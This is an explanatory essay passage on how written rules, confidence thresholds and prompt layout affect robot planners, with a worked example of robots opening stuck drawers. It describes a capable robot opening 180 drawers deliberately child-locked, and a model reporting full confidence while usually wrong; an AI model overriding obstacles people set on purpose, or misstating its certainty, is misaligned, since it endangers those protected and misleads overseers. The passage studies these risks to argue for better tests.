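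Written guidance can change a planner's decisions a great deal. Abstention jumped when Yeke and colleagues added a policy to the prompt, but they tested only written plans, and no robot moved. A rule such as "do not force the drawer" affects the arm only if something turns it into a different movement. The arm's controller doesn't process text, and a VLA trained only on successful pulls may not have learned a gentler response. To limit the force directly, engineers would have to translate the rule into a number, such as a cap of 16 N.

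Rules can also backfire if they depend on a model's confidence in its own answers. Pathak and Krishna told models to ask a person whenever they rated their chance of being right below a stated threshold. One model, Cosmos-Reason2, rated its confidence at 100 for every dropped object, even though it identified the cause only about a third of the time. It asked in 11% of cases under this rule, compared with 89% when the researchers stated the costs and left the decision to the model.

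The layout of a prompt can matter as much as its content. When "cannot be determined" was the last answer on the list, Qwen2.5-VL chose it for every dropped object. When it was the first, the model chose it 3% to 6% of the time. Giving the models better evidence was more useful. With ten lines of text summarising the robot's force readings, four of the six models identified the cause 46% to 54% of the time, compared with 31% to 34% from images alone. A rule for a household robot should therefore refer to something the robot can measure, so "let go if the drawer has not moved at 16 N" is safer than "stop if you are unsure".

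### Does better recovery reduce the need for caution?

A robot that recovers well needs less help, which is an argument for putting most of the effort into recovery. People who are asked fewer questions may also pay more attention to each one. The opposing argument is that a robot that is good at overcoming obstacles does more damage when its goal is mistaken.

To see when each argument holds, suppose robots encounter 1,000 stuck drawers, of which 700 are stiff and 300 have child locks. Each robot tries once and asks for help if it fails.

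| Robot | Stiff drawers opened | Locked drawers opened | Requests for help | Share of requests that involve a lock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 350 | 0 | 650 | 46% |
| Good with stiff drawers | 630 | 0 | 370 | 81% |
| Good with stiff drawers and locks | 630 | 180 | 190 | 63% |

The second robot supports the case for recovery. It asks far less often than the weak robot, and its failures are more informative. When it can't open a drawer, the drawer is probably locked, so it has good reason to stop after one attempt.

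The third robot asks least often and opens the most drawers, so it would look like the best of the three on an ordinary benchmark. But it has also opened 180 drawers that somebody had locked to protect a child. A failure to open them might have prompted it to ask, but it never had one. A force cap would stop a robot from breaking the locks but not from releasing them, since many child locks open with a light press in the right place.

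A robot that recovers better from failure needs less caution when an obstacle is accidental, but more when somebody put it there on purpose, because the robot will probably succeed in getting past it. FailSafe, Failing Forward and Physical Intelligence's experiments all measured how often robots completed tasks they were supposed to complete. To find out whether the same training also makes robots more likely to succeed when they should have stopped, researchers would need to include drawers that should stay shut and count how many the robot opens before and after training.
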